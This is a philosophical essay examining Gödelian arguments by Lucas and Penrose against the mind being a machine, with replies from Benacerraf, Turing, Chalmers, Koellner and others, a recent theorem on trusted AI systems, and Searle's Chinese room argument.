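People have good reasons to believe that ordinary arithmetic, here called A, is consistent. Its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so it should never produce a contradiction. In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen gave a more explicit proof, using a stronger form of induction than A allows. Anyone who accepts either argument can conclude that G(A) is true, although A cannot prove it.

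But a machine does not have to be limited to A. Adding Con(A), the arithmetical sentence stating that A is consistent, to A's axioms makes a new system, B. Since A proves "if Con(A), then G(A)", B can prove G(A) in one more step. But B also consists of axioms and mechanical rules, so it has its own unprovable sentence.

| System | Axioms | Some things it proves | What it cannot prove, if it is consistent |
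|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary arithmetic | if Con(A), then G(A) | Con(A), G(A) |
| B | A and Con(A) | G(A); if Con(B), then G(B) | Con(B), G(B) |
| C | B and Con(B) | G(B); if Con(C), then G(C) | Con(C), G(C) |

A person can continue down the table by reasoning that if A's axioms are true, then Con(A) is true, so all of B's axioms are true, and so on. A machine that uses the standard axioms of set theory can also prove G(A), G(B) and G(C).

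Lucas accepted that a machine could reproduce Gentzen's proof, but said that it would be a different machine from the one under discussion. He was right, which shows why ordinary arithmetic is a poor test case. A mechanist, someone who thinks that the mind is a machine, claims that some F covers everything a person can establish, including Gentzen's proof and every step in the table, and not just what A proves. If the mechanist is right, the person can prove that this F is consistent only if F can. A consistent F cannot prove this, so she could not either. Lucas needs some reason to think that she can.

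In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter thought that people might also run out of steps. Mathematicians can extend the table past every finite row by labelling the later rows with infinite numbers called ordinals. But no program can name all the ordinals that such a table needs, so every so often someone must invent a new way of naming them. Lucas replied that inventing names is the mechanist's problem, because the mind only has to take the next step, which is always easy. But that step is easy only if the mind already knows that the latest system is consistent.

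She could not safely assert every machine's Gödel sentence, because that sentence is false whenever the machine's system is inconsistent. She would first have to determine which systems are consistent. Suppose a program lists a system's theorems and halts if it finds a contradiction. The system is consistent if and only if the program runs forever, so determining this for every system means solving a version of the halting problem. No program can do that, and nobody has shown that people can. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, goes further, arguing that general theorems imply that Lucas's own arithmetic is inconsistent.

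The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes a related doubt that David Lewis raised in 1969. Lewis agreed that no machine could produce all of what he called Lucas arithmetic, which includes the Gödel sentences, but he saw no reason to believe that Lucas could either. Lucas replied that he needed only one relevant theorem. One is enough against any particular machine, but Lucas has to be able to find it for whichever machine the mechanist names, and Lewis was asking for evidence of that general ability.

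The philosopher Judson Webb posed a dilemma for Lucas. If Lucas has a definite method for beating any machine, a machine can follow it too. If he doesn't, we need some other reason to believe that he will always succeed. Lucas answered that people can get the hang of a style of argument that no program fully captures. Perhaps they can, but his argument was meant to prove that people have such abilities, so it cannot assume that they do.

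### Asking the mechanist

Lucas's cleverest reply was that the mechanist must supply the missing information about consistency. Suppose the mechanist claims that a particular machine is equivalent to Lucas. Lucas asks whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent, and Lucas rejects it as a model of his mind. If the mechanist says no, the machine must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. Lucas can then assert the machine's Gödel sentence.

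This works against a mechanist who names a machine and can answer the question. But a mechanist may not know the answer. Lucas says such a person has not done his homework and need not be taken seriously. Even so, a mechanist who cannot answer the question may lose the debate and still be right about minds.

When the mechanist does answer, Lucas learns something. Given the same information as a new axiom, the machine can also derive G(F). Lucas would object that adding an axiom makes it a different machine. But by that standard, Lucas is also different after hearing the answer, and the mechanist's claim was about Lucas before he heard it.

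Yee compares this mistake to that of a man who boasts that no photograph can capture what he looks like. When you hand him a photograph of himself, he points out that it doesn't show him holding that photograph. He is right, but the photograph may have been accurate when you took it.

Yee thinks the person in Lucas's argument gets similar help from the start, because somebody tells her what F's symbols mean. Suppose we replaced the symbols of ordinary arithmetic with arbitrary Chinese characters, using the character for "horse" to mean "there exists". Someone who did not know the code, or even that the system was about arithmetic, could hardly write down its Gödel sentence and see that it was true. If the person gets the key to the symbols, the machine should get it too, which will give it information that was not in F.

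Yee distinguishes Turing machines from formal systems, which take no input. This distinction also counts against the premise that everything a machine asserts is a theorem of one fixed system. One could write down a system that fits the machine's history so far, but the next conversation might make that system out of date.

Gödel's theorem still applies to a machine that takes input. If at some moment the machine's assertions are the theorems of a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, they don't include that system's Gödel sentence. But a comparison between a person and the machine is fair only if both have the same information.

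### Not knowing one's own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf questioned whether the person can find out which system F is. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper that he first published in 1967, rebuilt Lucas's argument as carefully as he could. He found that it derives a contradiction from three assumptions about a person and the output of some machine:

- The person can prove that the machine's output includes basic arithmetic.
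- The person can prove that she is able to prove everything in the machine's output.
- The machine's output includes everything that she can prove, along with its logical consequences.

Lucas concluded that the last assumption is false for every machine. Benacerraf pointed out that Gödel's theorems show only that the three assumptions cannot all be true. A person could be a Turing machine that is too complicated for her to find out which one she is. Gödel had drawn only an either-or conclusion from his theorem.

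She could be sure of her own consistency without being able to prove that F is consistent, even if she is F, because what we know about a thing often depends on how it is described. A woman in hospital may know that she is over fifty without knowing that patient 4417 is over fifty, even if she is patient 4417. To construct the sentence G(F), a person needs F's program, because G(F) encodes F's rules. But someone who knows "I am consistent" does not thereby know that a certain program with billions of instructions is consistent, even if that program is hers.

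In *Satan stultified*, Lucas complained that mechanism is empty if the mechanist will not specify the machine, because it then tells him only that he is himself. But the claim that some program could produce everything Lucas can prove is not empty, since Lucas thinks it is false. There could also be good evidence for this claim before anyone knows which program it is, just as a detective can have good evidence that one of the guests committed the murder before she knows which one.

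Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a kind of inconsistency, for claiming that Lucas is some machine even though, for each particular machine, there is an argument that Lucas is not that machine. But Lucas has such an argument only for machines he knows to be consistent. If he is a machine, his own program may be one that he cannot show to be consistent. An impossibility argument has to rule out every machine, including those that nobody can identify or check.

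### Machines that make mistakes

Turing challenged the premise that F is consistent long before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought that several theorems came close to proving this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible. He asked for machines to be treated as fairly as mathematicians. We give mathematicians another chance when they blunder while trying out new methods, but he expected people not to do the same for a machine.

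A machine can make mistakes without breaking down. In 1950 Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine works perfectly but prints something false. His example was a machine that generalises from experience, which will sometimes reach a wrong conclusion.

For example, imagine a program called Conjecturer. It tests statements of the form "every whole number has property P", where a routine calculation can show whether any given number has P. It checks the numbers from 0 to 39 and, if they all have P, prints the statement. It then keeps checking larger numbers, and prints "withdrawn" if one lacks P.

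Someone gives Conjecturer the statement that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so Conjecturer prints the statement. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so Conjecturer withdraws it.

We could write a formal system that describes this run. One of its theorems would be that, after testing 39, Conjecturer prints "n² + n + 41 is always prime". That theorem is true, even though the printed sentence is false. Lucas's argument needs a system whose theorems are the machine's assertions, but he assumes that a system describing the machine's operations is enough. A machine can have a consistent description and still make inconsistent assertions. Similarly, when a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, it has usually done all its multiplications correctly.

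Benacerraf made a related point about an imaginary machine called Maud. Neither Maud nor Lucas can prove her Gödel sentence from her axioms. Benacerraf saw nothing in Gödel's theorems to stop Maud from convincing herself informally that it is true, if Lucas is allowed to do so. Lucas replied that everything Maud does follows her program and so corresponds to some formal system, though perhaps not the one she uses for her official proofs. A formal system can describe what she does, but it doesn't follow that everything she convinces herself of is a theorem of a consistent system.

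Conjecturer would even assert G(A), the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic. G(A) has the right form because it is a claim about all numbers, that none of them encodes a proof of G(A). No number from 0 to 39 encodes such a proof, so Conjecturer prints G(A), and it will never withdraw the sentence if arithmetic is consistent. Conjecturer has no insight into why G(A) is true, but Gödel's theorem is not the reason it lacks that insight.

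Now suppose Conjecturer works through every statement of this form, a little at a time. The statements it prints and never withdraws are exactly the true ones, because a false one eventually fails a test. No formal system can prove all of these true statements without also proving some false ones. If one could, we could solve the halting problem, since "this program never halts" is a statement of the same form. We would run the program while listing the system's theorems, and eventually either the program would halt or the statement that it never halts would appear in the list.

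So the opinions that a simple mechanical program keeps need not match the theorems of any formal system. Conjecturer does not solve the halting problem, because it never marks an opinion as final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied trial-and-error procedures of this kind in 1965.

Lucas had considered a similar idea from the logician Hartley Rogers, who suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence, which would be false but would not lead to a contradiction. That is a real risk, but people also adopt plausible principles that turn out to be false.

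He also argued that if the machine chooses its axioms by definite rules, we can find a Gödel sentence for the whole procedure. In a footnote he stated the condition that some program could list the added axioms. A program can list every axiom that the machine ever adopts, but perhaps no program can list only the ones it keeps. For example, no program can list Conjecturer's lasting opinions without including other statements.

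Logicians can still write a sentence stating that a given trial-and-error machine never permanently accepts that sentence. If everything the machine permanently accepts is true, then this sentence is true and the machine never permanently accepts it. Mechanical trial and error therefore has limits too. But to see that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that the machine never permanently accepts anything false, which is at least as hard as knowing that a formal system is consistent.

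### Fallible people and inconsistent machines

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people are "not so much inconsistent as fallible". In his view, our contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and we give them up when we notice them. An inconsistent machine would keep its contradictions and assert anything at all, whereas we say that a person who does this has lost his mind.

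He is right that a person who occasionally contradicts himself does not go on to assert everything, but a machine need not do so either. An inconsistent system contains a proof of every statement, but a machine asserts them all only if it finds those proofs and accepts their conclusions. The logician Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Frege's axioms had implied that 0 = 1, but he had not asserted it. A program could likewise use faulty axioms and revise them when someone finds the fault. Logicians have also developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

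Lucas discussed a machine that hides its contradictions. Whenever it proves both a statement and its negation, it rejects the one with the longer proof. He complained that this machine would use a rule of inference only when it was convenient, whereas a reasonable person looks for the faulty assumption and gives it up. That is a good objection to this machine, but another program can also look for the faulty assumption.

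Lucas claimed that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results, and that only a fundamentally inconsistent machine would not be. The machine Conjecturer is a counterexample if we judge it by the opinions it keeps. Lucas judges people this way, because he excuses mistakes they later withdraw. If we excuse the machine's withdrawn mistakes too, its remaining assertions might not be the theorems of any formal system.

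Lucas also had to explain how people know that they are consistent. He said that we can resolve not to tolerate contradictions, and that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. But resolving to remove the contradictions we find does not show that none remain. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we might have to assume that we are consistent and still be inconsistent.

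In his retrospect, he added that knowledge does not require infallibility. People can know that arithmetic is consistent because they have excellent reasons to believe it, even though they could conceivably be wrong. This view is sensible, but it weakens his contrast with machines. If good reasons are enough for a person, they should be enough for a machine, which could then assert that F is consistent, and therefore that G(F) is true, without proving either in F.

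Lucas admitted that his argument "can avail us nothing" against someone who thinks our minds contain a contradiction too deep to surface in a lifetime. He replied that this view leads to nihilism, because a mechanist who accepts it can no longer trust any argument, including those for mechanism. This seems too pessimistic, since mathematicians kept reasoning after Russell found the contradiction in Frege's axioms, and much of what they had already proved did not depend on the faulty axiom.

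### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel*, the Birmingham philosopher C. H. Whiteley (1962) offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it and it is true, he is being inconsistent. If he avoids inconsistency by never asserting it, the sentence appears to be true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. By Lucas's reasoning, the rest of us can do something that his mind cannot, yet nobody would conclude that we have a different kind of mind from his. Whiteley doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle whether mechanism is true, but he did not claim that it is.

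J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas in 1990, arguing that he can step back, understand how Whiteley's sentence traps him and recognise that it is true. Another objection is that "consistently assert" has no exact meaning here, so the sentence may be defective, as "this sentence is false" seems to be, whereas G(F) is a definite statement about numbers. Whiteley's sentence therefore does not prove that people have the same limits as formal systems, but it casts doubt on the claim that only machines can face a truth that they cannot assert and others can.

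### What Lucas would still call a machine

Near the end of his 1961 paper, Lucas considered Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might behave quite differently from simple ones. He allowed that people might one day build a very complicated system of valves and relays that answered Gödel's question correctly and had a mind of its own. But he said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". So even if his argument succeeded, it would not show that engineers cannot build something that thinks.

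He probably conceded more than he needed to about such a system, and he should have conceded more about ordinary machines. If a system of valves and relays works by running a program, a Turing machine can reproduce what it does, however complicated it is. The system could assert true sentences that a given formal system cannot prove and still be a machine, as Conjecturer already does by guessing.

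## Ideal minds compared with limited machines

To use Lucas's argument against every machine, a person would have to know which formal systems are consistent, and anyone who always knew that could solve the halting problem. Some opponents of machine intelligence claim that people have such an ability. Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, argues in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* that the human mind is probably a halting oracle, something that can always tell whether a program halts, which no program can do.

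### Whether people can solve the halting problem

Holloway's main evidence is that programmers reliably write programs that halt when they should, and that nobody has managed to automate programming completely. But writing a program you understand is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary program halts. If a programmer uses only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, all her programs halt, and a machine could judge them correctly by printing "halts" every time. Machines can handle harder cases too. In 2006 Microsoft researchers described Terminator, a program that proves that loops in real device drivers eventually finish.

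The halting proof shows that no machine can correctly judge, for every program, whether it halts. To show that people escape this limit, we would need evidence about every program, which no test can supply. Suppose Ann correctly judges a million programs. A machine could store those million answers and print them on request, so her record doesn't prove that she isn't a machine. Stored answers are an implausible explanation of Ann's record, but a program with a large stock of general methods might match it too. Holloway writes that enough tests could make the probability that the mind is computational as low as we like, but he doesn't explain how they would rule out such programs.

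Ann's answers would also be hard to mark. If a program halts, the examiners can find out by running it, but if it runs forever, they need a proof. A machine that lists every proof in the examiners' formal system will eventually find the same proof. So Ann could beat all such machines only if the examiners could recognise truths that no formal system captures, which is the point in dispute.

Holloway knows that people can't answer every halting question. He replies that one can delete infinitely many entries from an oracle's table of answers and still have a table that no program could reproduce. That is true of some deletions but not others. If we delete every entry except those for programs with fixed loops, a simple program could reproduce the rest. He would need to show that no machine could correctly judge all the programs that people judge correctly.

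People struggle even with very small programs. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it halts. For machines with five states and two symbols, whose rule tables have only ten entries, an online group of mathematicians and amateurs proved in 2024 that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. The group used computer programs to settle whether each machine halts in almost all cases. It had also found a six-state machine that halts or runs forever depending on the answer to a question much like the Collatz problem.

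Holloway's other evidence is human invention. He cites a theorem by the computer scientist Leonid Levin and infers that no program can discover mathematical truths outside the limits of its code. But in Levin's technical sense of "information", the output of a short program that prints every theorem of geometry contains hardly any information beyond what is in the program's text, even when it includes a theorem that nobody has seen. Levin's result therefore doesn't rule out programs making discoveries.

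### Penrose's second argument

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose made a much better argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argued there that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) accepted this but did not think it threatened AI, because we might be a sound formal system without being able to tell that it is sound.

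Penrose thought we could tell that the system was sound, because we would see that its axioms were true and would not rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied that a system matching a whole brain need not look like a neat list of axioms. Logicians can convert any such system into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain.

Penrose's second argument avoids this problem because nobody has to inspect the system. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F captures every method of proof that I could in principle use. Then the argument runs as follows:

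1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my methods of proof are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an extra assumption. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
4. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains exactly those resources, so F′ can prove G(F′).
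6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers stated the supposition as "I know that I am F", so his version of the argument shows only that I could never find out which system I am. Penrose (1996) replied that he needed only "I am F". He concluded that we are not identical to any such system we could write down and consider, whether or not we ever believe that we are that system.

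A robot that really was F could follow the same steps, and it would falsely conclude that it was not F, so something in the reasoning must be wrong when a robot uses it. Penrose infers that no robot could reason as mathematicians do, but a mechanist can instead infer that nobody is justified in taking step 2.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers supported the mechanist's answer with a proof that he adapted from a result by the logician Martin Löb, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough. It shows that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even for someone who is not a computer. He used Gödel's method to build a sentence, G, that means "I do not believe G". "Believe" here means being able to assert something with complete certainty. The contradiction arises like this:

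1. Suppose I believed G. Then I would also believe that I believed it.
2. But G means that I do not believe G, so I would believe that too. My beliefs would contradict each other.
3. I am certain that my beliefs never contradict each other. So I conclude that I do not believe G.
4. That is exactly what G means, so now I do believe G.
5. By steps 1 and 2, my beliefs contradict each other.

The same problem would arise for an ideal mind that could do arithmetic, even if it were not a machine. The proof assumes only that the believer is certain of its own consistency, can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, and knows that it can draw simple inferences. Chalmers thought the last three assumptions harmless and pointed out that Penrose relies on them too. He concluded that we may be sound but can't be certain of it.

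A mathematician can still have excellent reasons to trust her methods, just as an experienced pilot has excellent reasons to expect a safe landing. But those reasons are not enough for Penrose's step 2, where she has to use her own soundness as a premise in proofs that are beyond doubt.

### Truth and soundness

Penrose replied that a believer can trust itself if it may assert only what he called P-sentences, each of which claims that a particular computation never halts. He imagined a believer that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else, though it may privately reflect that it is always right. Chalmers's G is not a P-sentence for this believer, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

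That answers the charge that self-trust is always contradictory. But Penrose's believer is a halting oracle, as he says himself, and the restriction would not protect a computer. If I am a computer, "I never assert G" means that a certain computation never prints G, which makes it a P-sentence. So complete self-trust is safe for Penrose's oracle but leads a computer into error, and someone who doesn't yet know whether she is a computer can't assume it is safe for her.

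The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed the book in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Penrose conceded Feferman's point that he had used "sound" in more than one sense. In some places Penrose needed only that a system be right about P-sentences, and in others he meant that everything the system proved was true.

The broader sense is risky because unrestricted talk about truth leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. The usual remedy is to apply "true" only to statements that do not contain the word. This restricted notion is enough for Lucas's argument, but the philosopher Peter Koellner argues in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) that Penrose's second argument needs unrestricted notions of truth and provability. F′ is supposed to cover all of my reasoning, including my reasoning about what is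 true and what I can prove.

Shapiro concludes in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he uses unrestricted notions of truth and knowability. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or require extra assumptions. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. The paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but rejects the resulting argument as implausible because it relies on a pathological feature. So the argument may be repairable, but there is not yet good reason to treat it as a proof about minds.

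### The ideal mathematician

The "I" in Penrose's argument is an idealised mathematician. As Holloway concedes, these arguments need some idealisation, because everything a real person says or writes in a lifetime fits into a finite list, and a program can print any finite list.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) grants his opponents a highly idealised mind. It knows every truth of basic logic, although most of these truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He also lets them assume that everything this mind can prove is true. Even so, results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that nobody can prove from his axioms for arithmetic, truth and ideal provability that the mind surpasses every machine.

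Turing machines are idealised too, since no real computer has an unlimited tape. But to idealise a computer, we know to add memory and leave the program alone. To idealise Ann, we would have to know what she would assert if she had unlimited time and memory and never made a mistake. That depends on how her mind works. If it works by computation, her ideal version may well be a computer too. We therefore can't describe the ideal mathematician first and then use the description to find out whether Ann is a computer. Koellner granted the idealisation only for the sake of argument and considered it unjustified.

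### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can ever settle. Philosophers call this Gödel's disjunction. The problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions to equations. Koellner gives an informal proof, which comes to this:

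1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements that an ideal human mathematician could prove.
2. She proves only truths, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true arithmetical statement that F cannot prove.
4. She can't prove it either, because she proves only what F proves. She can't disprove it, because it is true.
5. So if a machine matches her, there are mathematical questions that she can never answer.

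Both parts of the disjunction could be true, since a mind might surpass every machine and still be unable to answer some questions.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he didn't think he had proved this. He accepted that a finite rule might produce all the axioms we find evident. If one did, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. The mind would then be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and it would mistake this inability for unlimited power.

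One way to rule out this possibility would be to show that people can, in principle, settle every mathematical question. Nobody has found a question beyond all human proof, but that doesn't show that there are none. Suppose someone proved that no human could ever settle whether a certain program halts. If the program did halt, a person with enough time could find out by running it. So the proof would also show that the program never halts, which would settle the question. We could therefore never know that a question of this kind was beyond human proof, even if many were.

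Gödel thought that materialism was in trouble whether minds surpass all machines or there are mathematical problems we can't solve. If there are such problems, he argued, mathematics can't be only our own creation, because "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". But the inventors of chess didn't know who wins if both sides play perfectly. People who deny that machines originate anything make the same mistake when they assume that programmers know everything their programs will do.

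### A theorem about trusted AI systems

Two computer scientists have recently used Gödel's method to compare people directly with AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, start from these definitions:

- An AI system receives a problem and either answers it or says "don't know".
- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
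- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem is that an accurate system that people trust cannot reason at human level. In the simplest case, the system, A, always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. They describe a program, called Contrary here, much like the one in the halting proof. Contrary runs A on the question of whether Contrary halts, then loops forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs anything else.

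If A output "Contrary halts", it would be wrong. A is accurate, so it doesn't output this, and Contrary therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can reach this conclusion by the same reasoning, but A can never output it.

The theorem also holds for planning problems and for systems that choose their answers partly at random. In another version, a program uses A to predict whether the program itself will still be running after, say, a billion steps. If A outputs yes, the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A can't output yes until the billion steps are almost over, but people who trust that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running.

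The mathematics is fine, but people who trust A rely on a premise, "A is accurate", that they have not proved. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on evidence as well as proof, and they note that people might trust an inaccurate system. So a "provably correct" solution here means one that people can prove correct if they assume that A is accurate.

We could give A the same premise. A could then work out that Contrary halts, but if it ever gave that answer, Contrary would make the answer false. People avoid this difficulty because Contrary consults A and not them. A different AI system that trusted A could also say that Contrary halts, so the advantage comes from not being consulted by Contrary rather than from being human.

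We can do the same thing to Ann. Suppose that when asked whether a program halts, she always answers within a day, if only by saying "don't know". We write a program that shows Ann its own text and waits a day for her answer. The program loops forever if she says that it halts, and otherwise it halts. If Ann is accurate, the program will halt, but she can't say so, although an AI system that trusts her can.

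Contrary contains A's program, whereas nobody has a program for Ann. A defender of the contrast could point to this difference, which matters mathematically because the theorem requires A to be a program. But whether Ann's program stops is still a definite question that she can't answer correctly and others can. To count A's failure but not hers, one would have to assume a difference between people and machines that the theorem does not prove.

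The definitions are also stricter about machines because the system must never make a mistake, while a person needs only one correct proof and may be wrong about everything else. The main theorem doesn't cover systems that sometimes give wrong answers. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, but every probability such a system gives for a program must be within 0.25 of the truth, and few people could meet that standard either.

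Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall. They say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem becomes an impossibility argument only if a reader takes "human-level" in its everyday sense and overlooks that people would fail a comparable test.

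### A theorem that includes people

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Fabio Buono (2026) considers systems with a finite stock of symbols, starting formulas and rules for rewriting one formula as another. He claims that if such a system is consistent and expressive enough, there is at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce without outside help. He applies this limit to people as well as to AI systems, legal systems and economic models.

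In an appendix on language models, Buono considers the objection that humans are finite too and must have the same limit. He calls it "correct in its essential spirit" and accepts that the limit applies to human mathematical reasoning, if we can model that reasoning as such a system. Because he doubts that a language model alone is expressive enough for his theorem to apply, he considers a model combined with a program that checks its proofs.

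A serious problem with Buono's draft proof is its claim that a computer can always determine whether a system can derive a given formula by listing all the derivations. The computer will eventually find a derivation if there is one, but if there is none, the search may go on forever. For systems expressive enough for Gödel's theorem, no program can always determine whether a formula is derivable. Buono also claims that a system can't formulate its own limits, but ordinary arithmetic can, since its Gödel sentence states one of them.

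He is still right, in his appendix, to apply Gödel's theorem to people on the same condition as to machines. If everything a person could ever prove belongs to one consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, there are truths she can't prove. If it doesn't, the theorem sets no such limit on her, but we would need another reason to think that no machine could do the same.

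## The Chinese room, and what is true of the part that runs the program

Lucas and Penrose looked for a truth that a machine could not produce. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, granted that a machine could give all the right answers, but argued that it would still not understand any of them.

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it answer no, although nobody told them. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

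Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch and then a third, with English rules for matching the characters by shape and passing certain characters back out. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

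People also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing, because it has nothing he lacks in the Chinese case.

### The formal version

Searle later turned the story into an argument with numbered premises, in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. It uses two terms from linguistics. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics concerns what they mean. With the premises reordered, the main argument is:

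1. Syntax alone defines a computer program.
2. Minds have semantic contents. A thought about Kansas City or a cold beer is about something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind.

Searle also held that brains cause minds. He inferred that they can't do so solely by running a program, and that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He compared the second point to saying that a diesel engine needs at least as much power as his petrol engine to drive his car at the same speed. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show what a system must be made of to cause a mind.

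Searle concluded only that running the right program is not enough by itself for understanding. He agreed that machines can think, since he considered people to be machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it had the right causes inside it. But something can be insufficient by itself and still be most of what is needed. Every good chess player knows the rules, for example, even though knowing them isn't enough to play well. So even if the argument is sound, a computer might understand because of its program together with something else, such as its connections to the world.

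Searle thought that ordinary computers lack whatever else is needed. He pointed out that one could build a computer from toilet paper and small stones, and he called such materials "the wrong kind of stuff" to have thoughts about anything. He may be right that ordinary computers lack it, but that doesn't follow from his premises.

### Two machines in one room

Almost everyone agrees that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Searle's conclusion that there is no understanding in the room also depends on the hidden assumption that if the person doesn't understand, nothing else present does.

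This kind of inference fails in simple cases. Someone could work through the rule table of a Turing machine that adds, writing and erasing 1s, without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. If we asked her whether she was adding, she would say no, even though an addition has taken place and the sum is on the tape. Similarly, in 1948 Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, the person doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves.

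Yee uses the theory of computation to explain the Chinese room. The person in the room acts as a universal machine, which carries out whatever rules it receives. The rulebook describes a second machine, which takes in Chinese questions and gives Chinese answers. When the person follows the rulebook, both machines are running in the room.

| | The person | The machine that the rulebook describes |
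|---|---|---|
| Input | the rulebook and the Chinese questions | the Chinese questions |
| Activity | looks up rules and carries them out | answers questions in Chinese |
| If someone swaps the rulebook for one about chess | carries on as before | gives way to a chess player |

Yee's example is an ordinary computer running a program that describes a pocket calculator. The calculator has no separate software, so nobody could remove its "program" without removing the machine. But the computer treats the calculator program as input, so someone could replace it without changing the computer. Yee writes that the computer cannot add and can only bring about machines that do. That is an exaggeration, since real computer chips contain circuits for adding, but a universal machine without such circuits could also run the calculator program.

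He insists that neither computation is more real than the other, because both correctly describe the same hardware. So "does it understand Chinese?" is two questions, and Searle's story answers only the one about the person.

In a footnote, Yee writes that the theory of computation establishes only that there is a second computation, which might understand Chinese. To conclude that it does, we would have to accept the Turing test as proof of understanding, or else know that the second machine does what the brains of Chinese speakers do. We have no agreed standard for understanding like the one we have for addition, where anything that reliably gets the right sums is adding.

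Searle's assumption is much older than computers. In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until we could walk around inside it, as in a mill. We would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception. The same would be true of an enlarged brain. Leibniz could accept that because he thought that only substances without parts perceive. But Searle believes that brains cause minds, so he has to allow that a system can understand even if an observer inside it finds no understanding anywhere.

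### Memorising the rulebook

The systems reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person in it doesn't. Searle answered by imagining that the person memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

This answer uses the hidden assumption again, but in the other direction, because the system is now a part of the person. A part can have properties that the whole lacks. For example, when a laptop runs a simulation of an old games console, everything in the simulated console is in the laptop's memory, yet the console can freeze while the laptop works normally.

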